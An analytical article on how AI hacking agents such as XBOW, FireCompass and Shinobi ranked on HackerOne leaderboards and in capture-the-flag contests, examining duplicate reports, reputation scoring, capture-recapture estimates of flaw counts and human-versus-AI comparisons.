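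The figure of 3,031 points is an upper limit, because XBOW doesn't say how many reports went to Essential VDPs. It is also provisional, because a ranking counts triaged reports in full until programmes close them. XBOW says that most of its 303 triaged reports went to VDPs that had acknowledged the problem but hadn't fixed it. If programmes eventually closed all 303 as something other than resolved, XBOW would lose 2,121 points and keep 910, fewer than the expert in the example.

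HackerOne also publishes two averages. Its *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and Impact as average reputation per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50. In its example, Alice and Bob both have 141 reputation points, but Alice's Signal is 4.6 against Bob's 2.09, and her Impact is 15.83 against his 9.5. Alice's reports are more often valid and tend to be more severe, a difference that total reputation doesn't show.

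The two averages, Signal and Impact, also leave out some reports. Signal ignores duplicate, informative and withdrawn reports. If programmes resolved all of XBOW's triaged reports, its Signal would be above 6 out of 7, even though they had accepted only 41% of everything it submitted. Impact covers only reports that earned a bounty, so it wouldn't change if XBOW sent another thousand minor findings to companies that don't pay bounties.

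CyberScoop reported that XBOW had "a reputation score of around 17". This is almost certainly its Impact score, because Signal has a maximum of 7, and total reputation starts at 100 and would be higher for an account leading the country. An average of 17 is close to the 15 points given for a bounty at or slightly below a programme's average. That fits Prins's comment in the same article that XBOW's findings leaned towards low and medium severity.

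### The work around the agent

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, too many for XBOW to test, so XBOW's engineers built a system that scores websites by features such as login forms, firewalls, the underlying technology and the number of places where the site accepts requests. Large companies often run many near-copies of the same site for testing, and a flaw in one is likely to exist in the others. XBOW grouped these copies by comparing their content and screenshots, so the agent could concentrate on distinct sites.

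This makes it harder to compare XBOW with human hunters, because few individuals could build a system to survey thousands of sites before choosing where to start.

Whenever the agent reports a flaw, an automated "validator" checks it. To confirm cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run their own code in a visitor's browser, the validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the code runs. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW credited the result to such fixed, repeatable checks and warned against trusting a language model's report of a vulnerability. XBOW's own account, however, says that a language model performs some of the validation. In *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins called the validators XBOW's most notable contribution, because false reports from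 other AI tools were already a burden on security teams.

Another participant in the Hacker News discussion asked how many findings XBOW's staff had to review before submission to arrive at about 1,060 reports. XBOW's account doesn't include that number. Staff might have discarded one finding in twenty or half of them, and the more they discarded, the more of the reports' accuracy came from people rather than the agent.

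The number of attempts is also missing. De Moor told CyberScoop that the agent works within a time budget, and that more than 100 attempts at a task suggest engineers need to adjust the system.

### Did XBOW prove expert-level skill?

Waisman wrote that XBOW's global first place proved AI can "perform at the highest level of security research". But Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" and not yet in business impact. He thought they missed gaps in a company's workflow, which an attacker can exploit only by understanding what the application is supposed to do.

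De Moor described the same weakness in the Bloomberg report. On a medical website, he said, someone had to tell XBOW that prescriptions should be private, because the agent wouldn't understand that a doctor may look at many patients' prescriptions but a patient may not look at another patient's. No error message appears when a patient opens someone else's prescription, so a validator has nothing obvious to check.

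Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws hacking agents find vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and to confirm with a program. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner, looked at the badges on XBOW's profile and saw mostly basic types of flaw that automation can find, including cross-site scripting and data leaks.

Critics also say that cross-site scripting accounted for 90% of XBOW's score. The number comes secondhand from a post on X, whose author reportedly read it off HackerOne's rankings by type of flaw while XBOW was listed there. HackerOne does publish such rankings, so the method is plausible, but the boards have since changed and XBOW has not published its own breakdown, so the number is unconfirmed. In the Hacker News discussion, Dolan-Gavitt conceded that there were "definitely a lot of XSS" (cross-site scripting).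 He attributed this to how common the flaw is and added that many of XBOW's other findings were critical, including some that let an attacker run commands on a company's server.

De Moor rejected the charge that XBOW finds only easy bugs and promised to publish more complex examples. Dolan-Gavitt pointed to several that were already public:

- In Scoold, a question-and-answer program, the agent found a way around the login that let it read secret keys and other files on the server.
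- In a test environment, the agent noticed that the challenge itself was broken. It used a known flaw in Jenkins, a tool for building software, to repair the environment, and then solved the challenge.
- In GlobalProtect, a product that employees use to connect to company networks, the agent found a previously unknown flaw that affected more than 2,000 hosts.

The Scoold and Jenkins cases are good evidence that the agent could reason through a difficult problem, but neither explains the ranking. Scoold was part of XBOW's work on open-source software, where the agent could read the source code, and the Jenkins case was an exercise. The GlobalProtect flaw did come from the HackerOne campaign. It was a cross-site scripting flaw, which shows that a common type of flaw can still matter a great deal. It may also show how one discovery can lead to many reports, since a flaw in a shared product can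 justify a report to every company that uses it. XBOW doesn't say how many of its reports came from shared flaws like this.

Critics have also pointed to XBOW's low earnings, and de Moor acknowledged that the bounties so far had brought in less than the agent cost to run. This loss is weaker evidence about skill than it seems, because XBOW sent many reports to programmes that don't pay and wanted the results mainly to improve and advertise its product. The loss matters more for the fairness of the ranking, because XBOW had just raised $75 million and could run its agent at a loss for months, while an independent hunter has to earn a living from the same work. Prins similarly told CyberScoop that XBOW is a company with investors and several people behind the tool.

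Established hunters can start a quarter with the advantage of earlier reports that programmes haven't yet reviewed. XBOW says it had no such backlog when it reached the top of the US ranking.

XBOW's figures support a narrower claim than Waisman's. They show that by mid-2025, an agent with expert support could find hundreds of flaws in live company systems without access to the source code, and that the systems' owners accepted these flaws as real. The agent's skill on each target is unknown because XBOW hasn't published how many targets it tested. The 433 accepted reports would be about one for every five targets if it tested 2,000, and about one for every 46 if it tested 20,000.

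### How the rankings changed

HackerOne responded to the complaints by separating individuals from companies. Prins announced the plan after AI agents had been on the platform for five months, and HackerOne carried it out later that summer. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* calls the new category "collectives", which includes companies with AI agents and groups of people who work together.

After the change, one person no longer has to outscore a funded company to come first. But the collectives still differ in staff and computing budgets, and many people in the individual ranking use AI. Prins told Bloomberg that nearly all human hackers now use it in their work. Someone who runs an agent day and night can submit far more reports than someone who works by hand, and both earn points under the same rules.

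Visitors can filter out some of the volume. One setting restricts the ranking to programmes that pay bounties, which would exclude reports sent to VDPs. Another ranking, "Highest Critical Reputation", counts only points from accepted reports of high or critical severity. About two-thirds of XBOW's severity-rated findings were medium or low and would earn no points there. A competitor can still lead this ranking by searching more sites than anyone else.

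Until June 2026, Microsoft ranked outside researchers by points, under the system that gave half credit to the first duplicate. Microsoft's *From points to payouts* (2026) announced that from July the annual ranking would instead be based on bounty earnings. Microsoft now recognises the 100 highest earners of each year from July to June, along with the top ten in each eligible bounty programme. Researchers who submit a valid report but don't reach the top 100 are listed separately as honourable mentions.

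A ranking by money gives serious flaws much more weight than HackerOne's ranking does. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, an average of about $7,900 per report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). Ranked by money, a single $100,000 bounty would count for more than a dozen average ones. On HackerOne, a report with the highest possible bounty score counts for only about as much as eight accepted reports with no bounty.

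But a high total can still come from many small bounties. A researcher with 100 bounties of $1,000 ties with one who earned $100,000 for a single flaw, and the ranking doesn't show how many attempts either needed. Volume could matter a good deal here, because the 562 researchers whom Microsoft paid that year averaged only 4.5 eligible reports each, so an agent that produced even 100 would stand out. Bounty amounts also reflect what Microsoft most wants to fix, which may differ from what is hardest to find. The top-ten lists for each programme are more informative about skill, since they compare people who searched similar software.

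### AI agents on the boards in 2026

XBOW stopped trying to climb the rankings in August 2025. Waisman wrote that the company considered its question answered and would keep using HackerOne mainly to test experimental features. Other companies have claimed top places since then. HACKBOX claimed first place for the last quarter of 2025 in a press release that gives no report counts and calls the ranking both monthly and quarterly. In July 2026, FireCompass claimed second place for critical reputation, "ahead of XBOW", among US businesses that test web applications. Shinobi (2026) claimed first place in HackerOne's business ranking on 10 August.

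These are vendors' claims about different rankings on different days. HackerOne recalculates its leaderboards daily and resets them every quarter, so a company can announce its rank when it is highest. FireCompass's claim suggests that XBOW was still on at least one leaderboard in July 2026, but none of the announcements gives XBOW's overall position.

Shinobi's record looks very different from XBOW's. The company lists 161 vulnerabilities, about 15% of the number XBOW submitted. Only six were cross-site scripting, while 130 involved permissions, identity or business logic. In one case, the agent replaced the user identifier in a request with somebody else's and received personal data from another organisation. This is close to de Moor's example of one patient reading another's prescriptions, the kind of flaw XBOW struggled with in 2025. Shinobi says that its agent worked on only a handful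 of programmes at a time, and that programmes accepted more than 80% of its reports and the rest were duplicates.

If the figures are accurate, an agent can now lead the business ranking without submitting large numbers of minor findings. The figures are also consistent with a real improvement in capability since XBOW's win, although a different scaffold and choice of targets could explain some of the difference. Shinobi's staff checked every finding and submitted mostly those of high or critical severity, so the acceptance rate reflects their selection as well as the agent's accuracy. Like XBOW, the company doesn't say how many targets its agent searched without success.

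HackerOne maintains that people still have an advantage over AI. Zorz (2026) interviewed its chief executive, Kara Sprague, on the subject in November for *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*. HackerOne sells companies access to human researchers and Shinobi sells an AI agent, so each has a commercial interest in its answer.

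## Duplicate reports: what happens when agents and people search the same targets

The AI agent that FireCompass ran on HackerOne in 2026 often reported flaws that companies already knew about. Programmes marked three of its reports as duplicates for every one they accepted. FireCompass concluded that its agent was good at finding flaws but too slow at reporting them.

### FireCompass's argument

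In the main part of the trial, from April to June, the agent filed 150 reports:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (triaged or resolved) | 19 | 12.7% |
| Duplicate | 58 | 38.7% |
| Informative | 49 | 32.7% |
| Not applicable | 6 | 4.0% |
| Undecided | 18 | 12.0% |

FireCompass (2026) describes the budget of about $5,000 a month as spending on cloud and AI computing. But in a press release it also includes human oversight, so it is unclear whether the sum covers the people who checked the reports.

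The company advertised a "top three" ranking. It took the rankings on 17 July from HackerOne leaderboards that it had filtered to show only US businesses testing web applications. The agent ranked third for the quarter that had just ended. It also ranked second for critical reputation and first among newcomers, but those leaderboards covered a quarter only 17 days old. Ranking third with 19 accepted reports suggests that the filtered leaderboard had few strong entrants, although some large bounties could have added many points. HackerOne did not verify the announcement.

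FireCompass counts the 58 duplicates and 19 accepted reports as 77 real flaws, or 51.3% of everything it filed. It says other researchers reported the 58 flaws "minutes or hours" earlier. A person had to check each finding before submission, and the company paid for one review shift a day instead of three, so findings waited. On this view, speed rather than skill held back the agent's rank, and buyers should ask how many of a tool's findings were real.

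Programmes also marked 55 reports as informative or not applicable, almost as many as they marked as duplicates. Submitting those 55 reports sooner would not have got them accepted.

The review delay is also a good explanation for the duplicates only if rivals could find the same flaws very quickly. Suppose the agent works around the clock and reviewers approve findings immediately during one eight-hour shift. Findings from outside the shift wait up to 16 hours, so the average wait across all findings is a little over five hours. In the simple race model from earlier, these waits would halve the agent's credited findings only if its rivals together needed about four hours on average to find each flaw. If the rivals needed ten days, the waits would reduce its credited findings by about 2%.

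Rivals may have been that fast on new targets. FireCompass sent its agent to newly added targets first because it expected fewer duplicates there, and other companies can do the same. But a flaw that somebody finds within hours is probably not difficult to find, unless a very large crowd was searching. The more of the duplicates the delay explains, the less we can infer from them about the agent's skill.

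### What a duplicate shows

A duplicate shows that the programme already knew about the reported issue, but it shows that the issue was a real flaw only if the programme accepted the original report. HackerOne deducts 5 points for a duplicate of a "not applicable" report, so duplicates of invalid reports do occur. FireCompass calls all 58 of its duplicates valid but doesn't say how many of the original reports the programmes had accepted.

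A report can also be a duplicate because the company already knew about the flaw, even if no other outside researcher reported it first. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff also check the company's own list of known issues. If the flaw is there, GitLab may have known about it for months, and a quicker review would not have helped the reporter.

A report marked as a duplicate can also contain original work. HackerOne lets programmes treat another instance of a reported flaw as a duplicate if the planned fix would cover it too. An agent might be the first to find a flaw on one page and still receive no credit because somebody had reported the same flaw elsewhere on the site.

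Even when both reports are valid, a duplicate is more likely to describe an easy flaw. Suppose an agent finds 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each of ten rivals has a 30% chance of having reported any given easy flaw and a 1% chance for a hard one. About 49 of the easy findings and five of the hard ones will be duplicates, so about nine in ten duplicates describe easy flaws.

One exception is Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm independently found it within days of each other.

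To tell whether FireCompass's agent was skilled but slow, an outsider would need to know how long after the original each duplicate arrived, how difficult the flaws were, and how many other people had found them. FireCompass described the timing only as "minutes or hours". It may not know much more, because HackerOne lets each programme decide whether the sender of a duplicate can see the original report.

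FireCompass published severity ratings for the agent's findings, but no separate ratings for the duplicates. Of 101 rated reports, 64.4% were high or critical. Severity measures how much harm a flaw could do, so these ratings don't show how hard the flaws were to find. The company's examples of serious findings include a login that accepted a default password and a secret key that anyone could read in a page's source code. Another example, a command injection in a tool that generates installers, may have taken more work. The company did not publish how many others found the same flaws.

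Under HackerOne's rules, a duplicate can earn 2 points, so the 58 duplicates could have earned up to 116, compared with 133 for the 19 accepted reports before bounties. However, EC-Council (2026), which has invested in FireCompass, wrote in a press release that duplicates "received no leaderboard credit". That is true of the critical-reputation board, which counts only accepted reports. HackerOne has since added a separate scheme, the *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*, in which the first five duplicates of a flaw can also earn points.

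### What overlap can measure

One duplicate is weak evidence about skill, but researchers can use the overlap between two complete lists of findings to estimate how many flaws exist. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them, returns them and later catches a second batch. The share of the second batch that is marked is an estimate of the share of the lake's fish that were in the first batch.

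Suppose that searcher A finds 40 flaws in a program, searcher B finds 30, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. A found 12 of B's 30 flaws, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, then A found about 40% of them, and the total is about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. In general,

estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) ÷ (findings in common)

Together, A and B found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 would remain unfound. With lists this short, chance can change the estimate a good deal. An overlap of 8 would have given an estimate of 150, and an overlap of 16 an estimate of 75.

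The estimate is wrong if the searchers tend to find the same flaws. Suppose that the program really has 200 flaws, 50 of them easy and 150 hard. A finds 30 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and B finds 19 easy ones and 11 hard ones. They work independently, so the expected overlap is

30 × 19/50 + 10 × 11/150 ≈ 12

The two lists again have 40 and 30 findings, with 12 in common, so the formula still gives about 100 flaws. But there are actually 200, and A found only 20% of them. The estimate is half the true number because both searchers found easy flaws more often than hard ones, even though neither copied the other.

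The formula can instead overestimate the total if the searchers have different specialities. If A mostly tests login pages and B mostly tests payments, they will share few findings, which raises the estimate.

Other researchers or the companies themselves had already reported 58 of the 77 valid flaws found by the FireCompass agent, or about 75%. If those 77 were a fair sample of the flaws on the sites, everyone else had already found about three quarters of the total. The duplicate rate therefore estimates how thoroughly the others had searched. Judging the agent would require knowing what share of the flaws known to others it also found.

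FireCompass's figures don't show what share of the flaws known to others the agent also found. It found 58 of these flaws, which would be 73% if the others knew of 80 on the sites it searched, but only about 6% if they knew of 1,000. HackerOne has everyone's reports and could calculate the share, at least for programmes where it knows which sites the agent searched.

### How often people found the same flaws

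Before AI agents became common, several researchers studied how often people independently found the same flaw. They mostly wanted to advise governments, which sometimes keep flaws secret so they can use them for spying. Keeping a flaw secret is more dangerous if someone else is likely to find it too.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 records of vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. They used only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it before the public learned of it. The overall rate was 12.7%, but it varied a lot:

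| Software | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|
| Android (July 2015 to November 2016) | 21.9% (77 of 352) |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome (2009 to 2017) | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) |
| OpenSSL | about 3.5% (2 of 57) |

The true rates are probably higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. A review delay of a few hours would rarely have changed who reported those flaws first.

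Herr and colleagues summarise *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), in which Ablon and Bogart at the RAND Corporation examined a small private collection of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which attackers can use before the software's maker knows about them. On average, the public discovered only 5.76% of these flaws within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two studies to their data and methods. The flaws in RAND's collection may also have been harder to find than those that researchers usually report to vendors.

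The rate also depends on how duplicates are counted. Finifter and colleagues had earlier put it at 4.6% for Chrome, less than half of what Herr and colleagues found. Herr and colleagues also had to lower their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because they had trusted Chrome's "duplicate" labels. Some of those duplicates came from one person reporting a bug twice, and others from Google's automated testing system, ClusterFuzz, finding bugs it had already found.

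A rediscovery rate also differs from the share of reports that are duplicates. Suppose researchers report ten flaws, nine of them once and the tenth eleven times. The rediscovery rate is 10%, since only one of the ten flaws had more than one finder, but half of the 20 reports are duplicates. Comparing FireCompass's 38.7% with the 12.7% from 2017 therefore can't show whether collisions have become more common.

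Herr and colleagues count it as a rediscovery when two people find a bug with the same publicly available tool. That makes sense for their question, because a criminal can use the tool too. But the two searches are hardly independent, and a capture-recapture estimate that treated them as independent would make the software look closer to bug-free than it is.

### Agents that find the same things

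AI agents may duplicate each other's findings more often than people do, since many of them run on the same few models. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. He said that members of the security list spent much of their time telling people that a bug had been fixed a week or a month before. An extra review shift would not have helped reporters who were that late.

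Other maintainers describe the same trend with less precise figures. A developer who sorts 20 to 40 security reports a week for Node.js writes in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) that AI tools wrote almost all of them and that the team usually gets "3-5 duplicates". Duplicates make up roughly one in eight reports if he means per week, or at least three quarters if he means per flaw.

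Published fixes may also prompt many searches at once. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data transfer program, says that whenever the project announces fixes, many researchers give them to their AI models and look for similar mistakes. The researchers start from the same fixes, often with similar tools.

The study by Simecek and colleagues shows more clearly how alike models are. With a briefing, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and all ten missed another 11. Independent searchers with an equal chance of finding every flaw would almost never produce this pattern. If each model had about a 19% chance of finding each flaw, all ten would be expected to miss about 11, but the chance of all ten finding any particular flaw would be less than one in ten million.

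Models may find and miss the same flaws because similar training gives them shared blind spots, or because some flaws are easier than others for everyone, people included. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the overlap between models with the overlap between models and human experts on the same code.

HackerOne argues that people add variety. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz that more models don't necessarily bring different perspectives if their training data is similar. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, written from HackerOne's side, goes further, claiming that running one model a hundred times gives "variations of one kind". This argument suits HackerOne's business, and neither source gives figures for the overlap.

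### Several tools on curl

People have tried many AI tools on curl, which makes it an attractive place to look for such figures:

- In June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and produced a list of 22 issues. The project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, described the work.
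- In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The maintainers rated it "high", a level they had given to only two flaws since 2021.
- In November, the same scanner reported 45 more vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was simply wrong.

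AISLE's systems had already found five vulnerabilities in curl. In a post that Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, linked to, the company also claimed to have found six after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. But the June review did lead to a confirmed vulnerability, so AISLE may have been comparing results over a narrower period or on a particular version.

The tools may overlap more than it appears. Each one found something new, but curl's maintainers fix flaws between scans, so a later tool can't find most of what an earlier one found. New code also brings new flaws. Measuring the overlap would require running several tools on the same version of curl and comparing all their lists.

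Stenberg thinks that if Anthropic had not reported the 45 findings, other people with capable tools would probably have done so. Curl had already provided a partial test of this by refusing vulnerability reports throughout July. He expected a flood of reports when the project reopened, with more duplicates than usual. But Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven in the first week, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability of low severity. Curl had been getting more than one report a day in May, so there was no sign that researchers had saved up a month of findings. They may have found little in July, or moved to projects that were still accepting reports.

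### The surge in reports

Lee (2026) writes in HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* that the platform's AI-driven report volume began in February 2026, when more capable models and tools became available. Lee calls January the end of a "human-only" era, which can't be literally true because XBOW's agent led the US ranking in 2025. But the increase was large, and similar ones occurred elsewhere. The table's figures come from Lee, Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (2026), Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, and a Stenberg post quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026).

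| Platform or project | Reports received | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Up 130% on the year in the third quarter of 2026 | Lee |
| Immunefi (cryptocurrency) | Up 136% on the year in the first nine months of 2026 | Ng |
| HackenProof (cryptocurrency) | About 6,100 a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times the number in December 2025 | Ng |
| Elastic (search software) | Over 1,390 in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined | Elastic |
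| curl | In May 2026, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024 | Willison |

None of these sources gives a platform-wide duplicate rate before and after February. Lee writes that duplication was higher in programmes with open-source code, because several researchers run AI scanners over the same files. Sprague told Zorz that since January 2025, submissions had grown 2.8 times and valid reports 1.9 times. The share of valid reports therefore fell by about a third. She listed duplicate, informative, out-of-scope and spam reports among the main kinds of other reports, but said a growing share was still awaiting a decision.

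An earlier press release from HackerOne was more positive. Submissions had grown 76% in a year, and the share that HackerOne confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25%. The two accounts may differ because of their dates, or because "valid" and "confirmed exploitable" are different measures.

At curl, the number and quality of reports both rose. The project ended its bounty on 1 February because of worthless AI-written reports, then returned to HackerOne in March without a bounty. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the maintainers were confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. He also noticed very detailed duplicates that he thought people could not have written. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but ending the bounty may also have driven away people who submitted guesses for money.

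A flaw that stays open longer gives more people time to report it. In its *Security Research Report 2026*, HackerOne (2026) says that companies fix critical vulnerabilities 61% faster than two years ago, but the backlog of valid, unresolved findings has grown by 131%. A larger backlog would lead to more duplicates even if searchers had not changed.

### Changes in pay and access

HackerOne paid researchers more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. Submissions grew much faster, so the average report probably earned less. Sprague says programmes now pay more for critical and novel findings, and less or nothing for duplicates, minor flaws and findings that others could automate.

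Platforms and projects have also made it harder to submit reports:

- HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty programme. Its own AI agents handle close to half of all reports, including clear duplicates, and companies have more control over who may submit and how much.
- Node.js accepts reports through HackerOne only from researchers with a Signal score of at least 1.0. Since 19 February, new researchers without a score have had to contact the team another way, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).
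- Immunefi has introduced a tool that can warn researchers about a duplicate before they submit it.
- Firedancer, a cryptocurrency project, makes researchers destroy one SOL, a unit of the Solana currency, for each report that they want it to consider for a bounty. They lose the coin even if the report is a duplicate.
- Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where other searchers can see what the project already knows.

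Some of these rules change which flaws are worth reporting. Under Firedancer's rule, a researcher who expects a 20 SOL bounty for a valid first report should submit only if the chance of getting it is above 5%. An agent that is usually second to report a flaw may then stop reporting real flaws, which would make its record look more accurate even though its ability to find flaws had not changed.

Newcomers also face longer waits. The article in Infosecurity Magazine describes a change that has staff first check reports from researchers with a record of valid, non-duplicate findings. A new agent may therefore get its points later than an established one, even if both found the flaw at the same time.

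### Comparing a rank from 2026 with one from 2025

These changes make it harder to compare agents across years. Of the reports that programmes either accepted or marked as duplicates, 32% were duplicates for XBOW in 2025 and 75% for FireCompass in 2026. At those rates, an agent that found 100 valid flaws each year would have 68 reports accepted in 2025 and 25 in 2026. Its reputation gain, excluding any points for bounties or duplicates, would fall from 476 to 175 points.

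The two companies had different agents and searched different targets, so the rise from 32% to 75% doesn't measure a trend. The rate can also vary a lot within one year. Shinobi says fewer than 20% of its reports in 2026 were duplicates. The type of flaw alone can't explain the difference, because many of Shinobi's findings involved permissions, and broken access control was also FireCompass's largest category. Shinobi focused on a few programmes at a time, which may have helped it find flaws that quicker searches missed.

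A rise in duplicates lowers everyone's points, but it changes the ranking only if it affects some competitors more than others. It should hurt agents that look for common flaws on popular targets, especially if they wait for human review. Agents that find unusual flaws, or report within minutes, should lose less. A high place in 2026 is therefore stronger evidence than one in 2025 that an agent either reported quickly or found unusual flaws, but the ranking doesn't show which.

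## Hacking contests with a fixed set of challenges

In a capture-the-flag contest, every team gets the same list of challenges, so an agent can't win by searching thousands of sites that its rivals have no time for, as it could on HackerOne. Because the list is fixed, everyone can also see how many challenges an agent failed to solve.

Scale still matters when the set of challenges is fixed. Five people can work on about five challenges at once, while an AI team can run one copy of its agent on every challenge, or twenty copies on the hardest. Speed matters too, because when many teams can solve every challenge, the tiebreak ranks them by speed. According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), winning then takes more agents, better agents and faster processors, and therefore more money. One winning team ran several models in parallel, including a small, fast one for the easiest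 challenges and a slow one that reasoned more deeply.

### A race for 20th place

Petrov and Volkov's *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes two contests that their organisation, Palisade Research, opened to AI teams in March 2025. The first, AI vs. Humans, gave 403 registered teams 48 hours to solve 20 challenges.

The organisers made it easy for agents to take part by using only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges (reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code), all of which competitors could solve on their own machines. Palisade tested one of its agents on older challenges in the same style and aimed for a difficulty at which it would solve about half. The contest turned out to be easier than intended. The same agent solved 14 of the 20 challenges, and four of the seven AI agents in Palisade's table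 solved 19.

The best AI agent, CAI, came 20th. That put it in the top 5% of registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so CAI ranked first among the teams that did not. The teams in places 20 to 33 each solved 19 challenges and were ranked by speed alone.

The challenges were too easy to show which of the leading agents was best. Three of them solved the same number. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, another entrant had spent 17 hours, and the third agent, Palisade's second, was Anthropic's ready-made coding agent, Claude Code, with a prompt for hacking contests.

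Anthropic also entered Claude, which started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving apartments. It solved 19 challenges and came 30th. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd of 161 teams, and first among the AI teams, if it had started on time. This conflicts with Palisade's table, which puts other AI agents 20th and 21st. But on Anthropic's figures, starting half an hour late in a two-day contest lowered Claude's rank by eight places without changing how many challenges it solved.

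Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at the same time, and Anthropic suggests that one copy per challenge might have been faster. Even so, the fastest human team kept pace with Claude for about the first 17 minutes. Players from the quick human teams told Palisade they already knew the standard techniques for such problems. Many top human teams had five members, but a team of two came second, so team size alone didn't determine rank among people either.

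### One hour of whose effort?

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much harder for the agents. It had 62 challenges and lasted five days, and 8,129 human teams registered. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th, which Petrov and Volkov describe as the top 10%. But more than half of the registered teams solved nothing. Among those that solved at least one challenge, CAI was in about the top 21%.

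A fixed set of challenges gives every team the same targets only if every agent can attempt them. Palisade's Claude Code agent fell from 21st place in the first contest to 2,496th in the second, where it solved five challenges. About two thirds of the challenges in the second contest required interacting with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed the agent's scaffold for that.

Since no agent came close to finishing this list, Petrov and Volkov could use it to estimate how difficult a challenge AI can solve. They borrowed a method from METR, a research organisation that compares AI success rates with the time people need for the same tasks. The human times came from Hack The Box, which measures how long a median participant takes from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI succeeds half the time on challenges that take this participant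 about one hour.

The paper's abstract says that agents can "reliably" solve challenges of this length, but at a 50% success rate they fail half of them. The human times are also rough. If a participant opens a challenge, goes to bed and solves it in the morning, the night counts as time spent working. People who give up never submit a flag, so the median time on a hard challenge comes only from the unusually able people who finished.

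Comparing agents with top teams would change the estimate. Suppose agents solve half of a group of challenges that each take a typical participant 60 minutes and an expert 20. The same result then corresponds to an hour of typical effort or 20 minutes of expert effort. When Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation with different shares of the top-ranked teams, the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude, but they could still differ by a factor of three. It also isn't entirely clear whose time their one-hour estimate refers to. The text refers to a median participant, while the graph behind the estimate is labeled "top 1% human teams".

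### NeuroGrid

In November 2025, Hack The Box gave AI teams and human-only teams the same 36 challenges for 72 hours in a contest called NeuroGrid. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* analyses the 120 AI teams and 958 human teams that attempted at least one challenge. It compares their solve rates, meaning the share of teams that solved a challenge, and the speed of the teams that solved it:

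| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI ÷ human | Speed, AI ÷ human |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | about 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The AI teams had human help. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entry that came fifth with 38 of 45 flags (some challenges had several). Its developer watched for agents that had stopped and prompted them to try something else. The entry began with a free model on six machines, which solved eight challenges, and then moved the unsolved ones to stronger models. To save money, the developer waited until the last day to try one of the strongest setups, which solved four more challenges, two of them hard. With a larger budget, the same models might well have placed higher.

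The ratio of 3.2 depends heavily on how Hack The Box calculated it. The company averaged the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that hardly anyone solved counts as much as one that hundreds solved. Suppose 48 of the 120 AI teams and 192 of the 958 human teams solve an easy challenge, a ratio of 2. Three AI teams and four human teams solve a hard one, a ratio of 6. The average ratio is 4, although the AI teams' average solve rate over the two challenges is only about twice the human teams' rate.

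Teams that solved nothing also affect the ratio. They made up 54% of the active human teams but only about 27% of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and human teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Some of the human teams that solved nothing probably tried hard and failed, but others may have opened one challenge and left, so much of the AI teams' overall lead may come from a difference in commitment.

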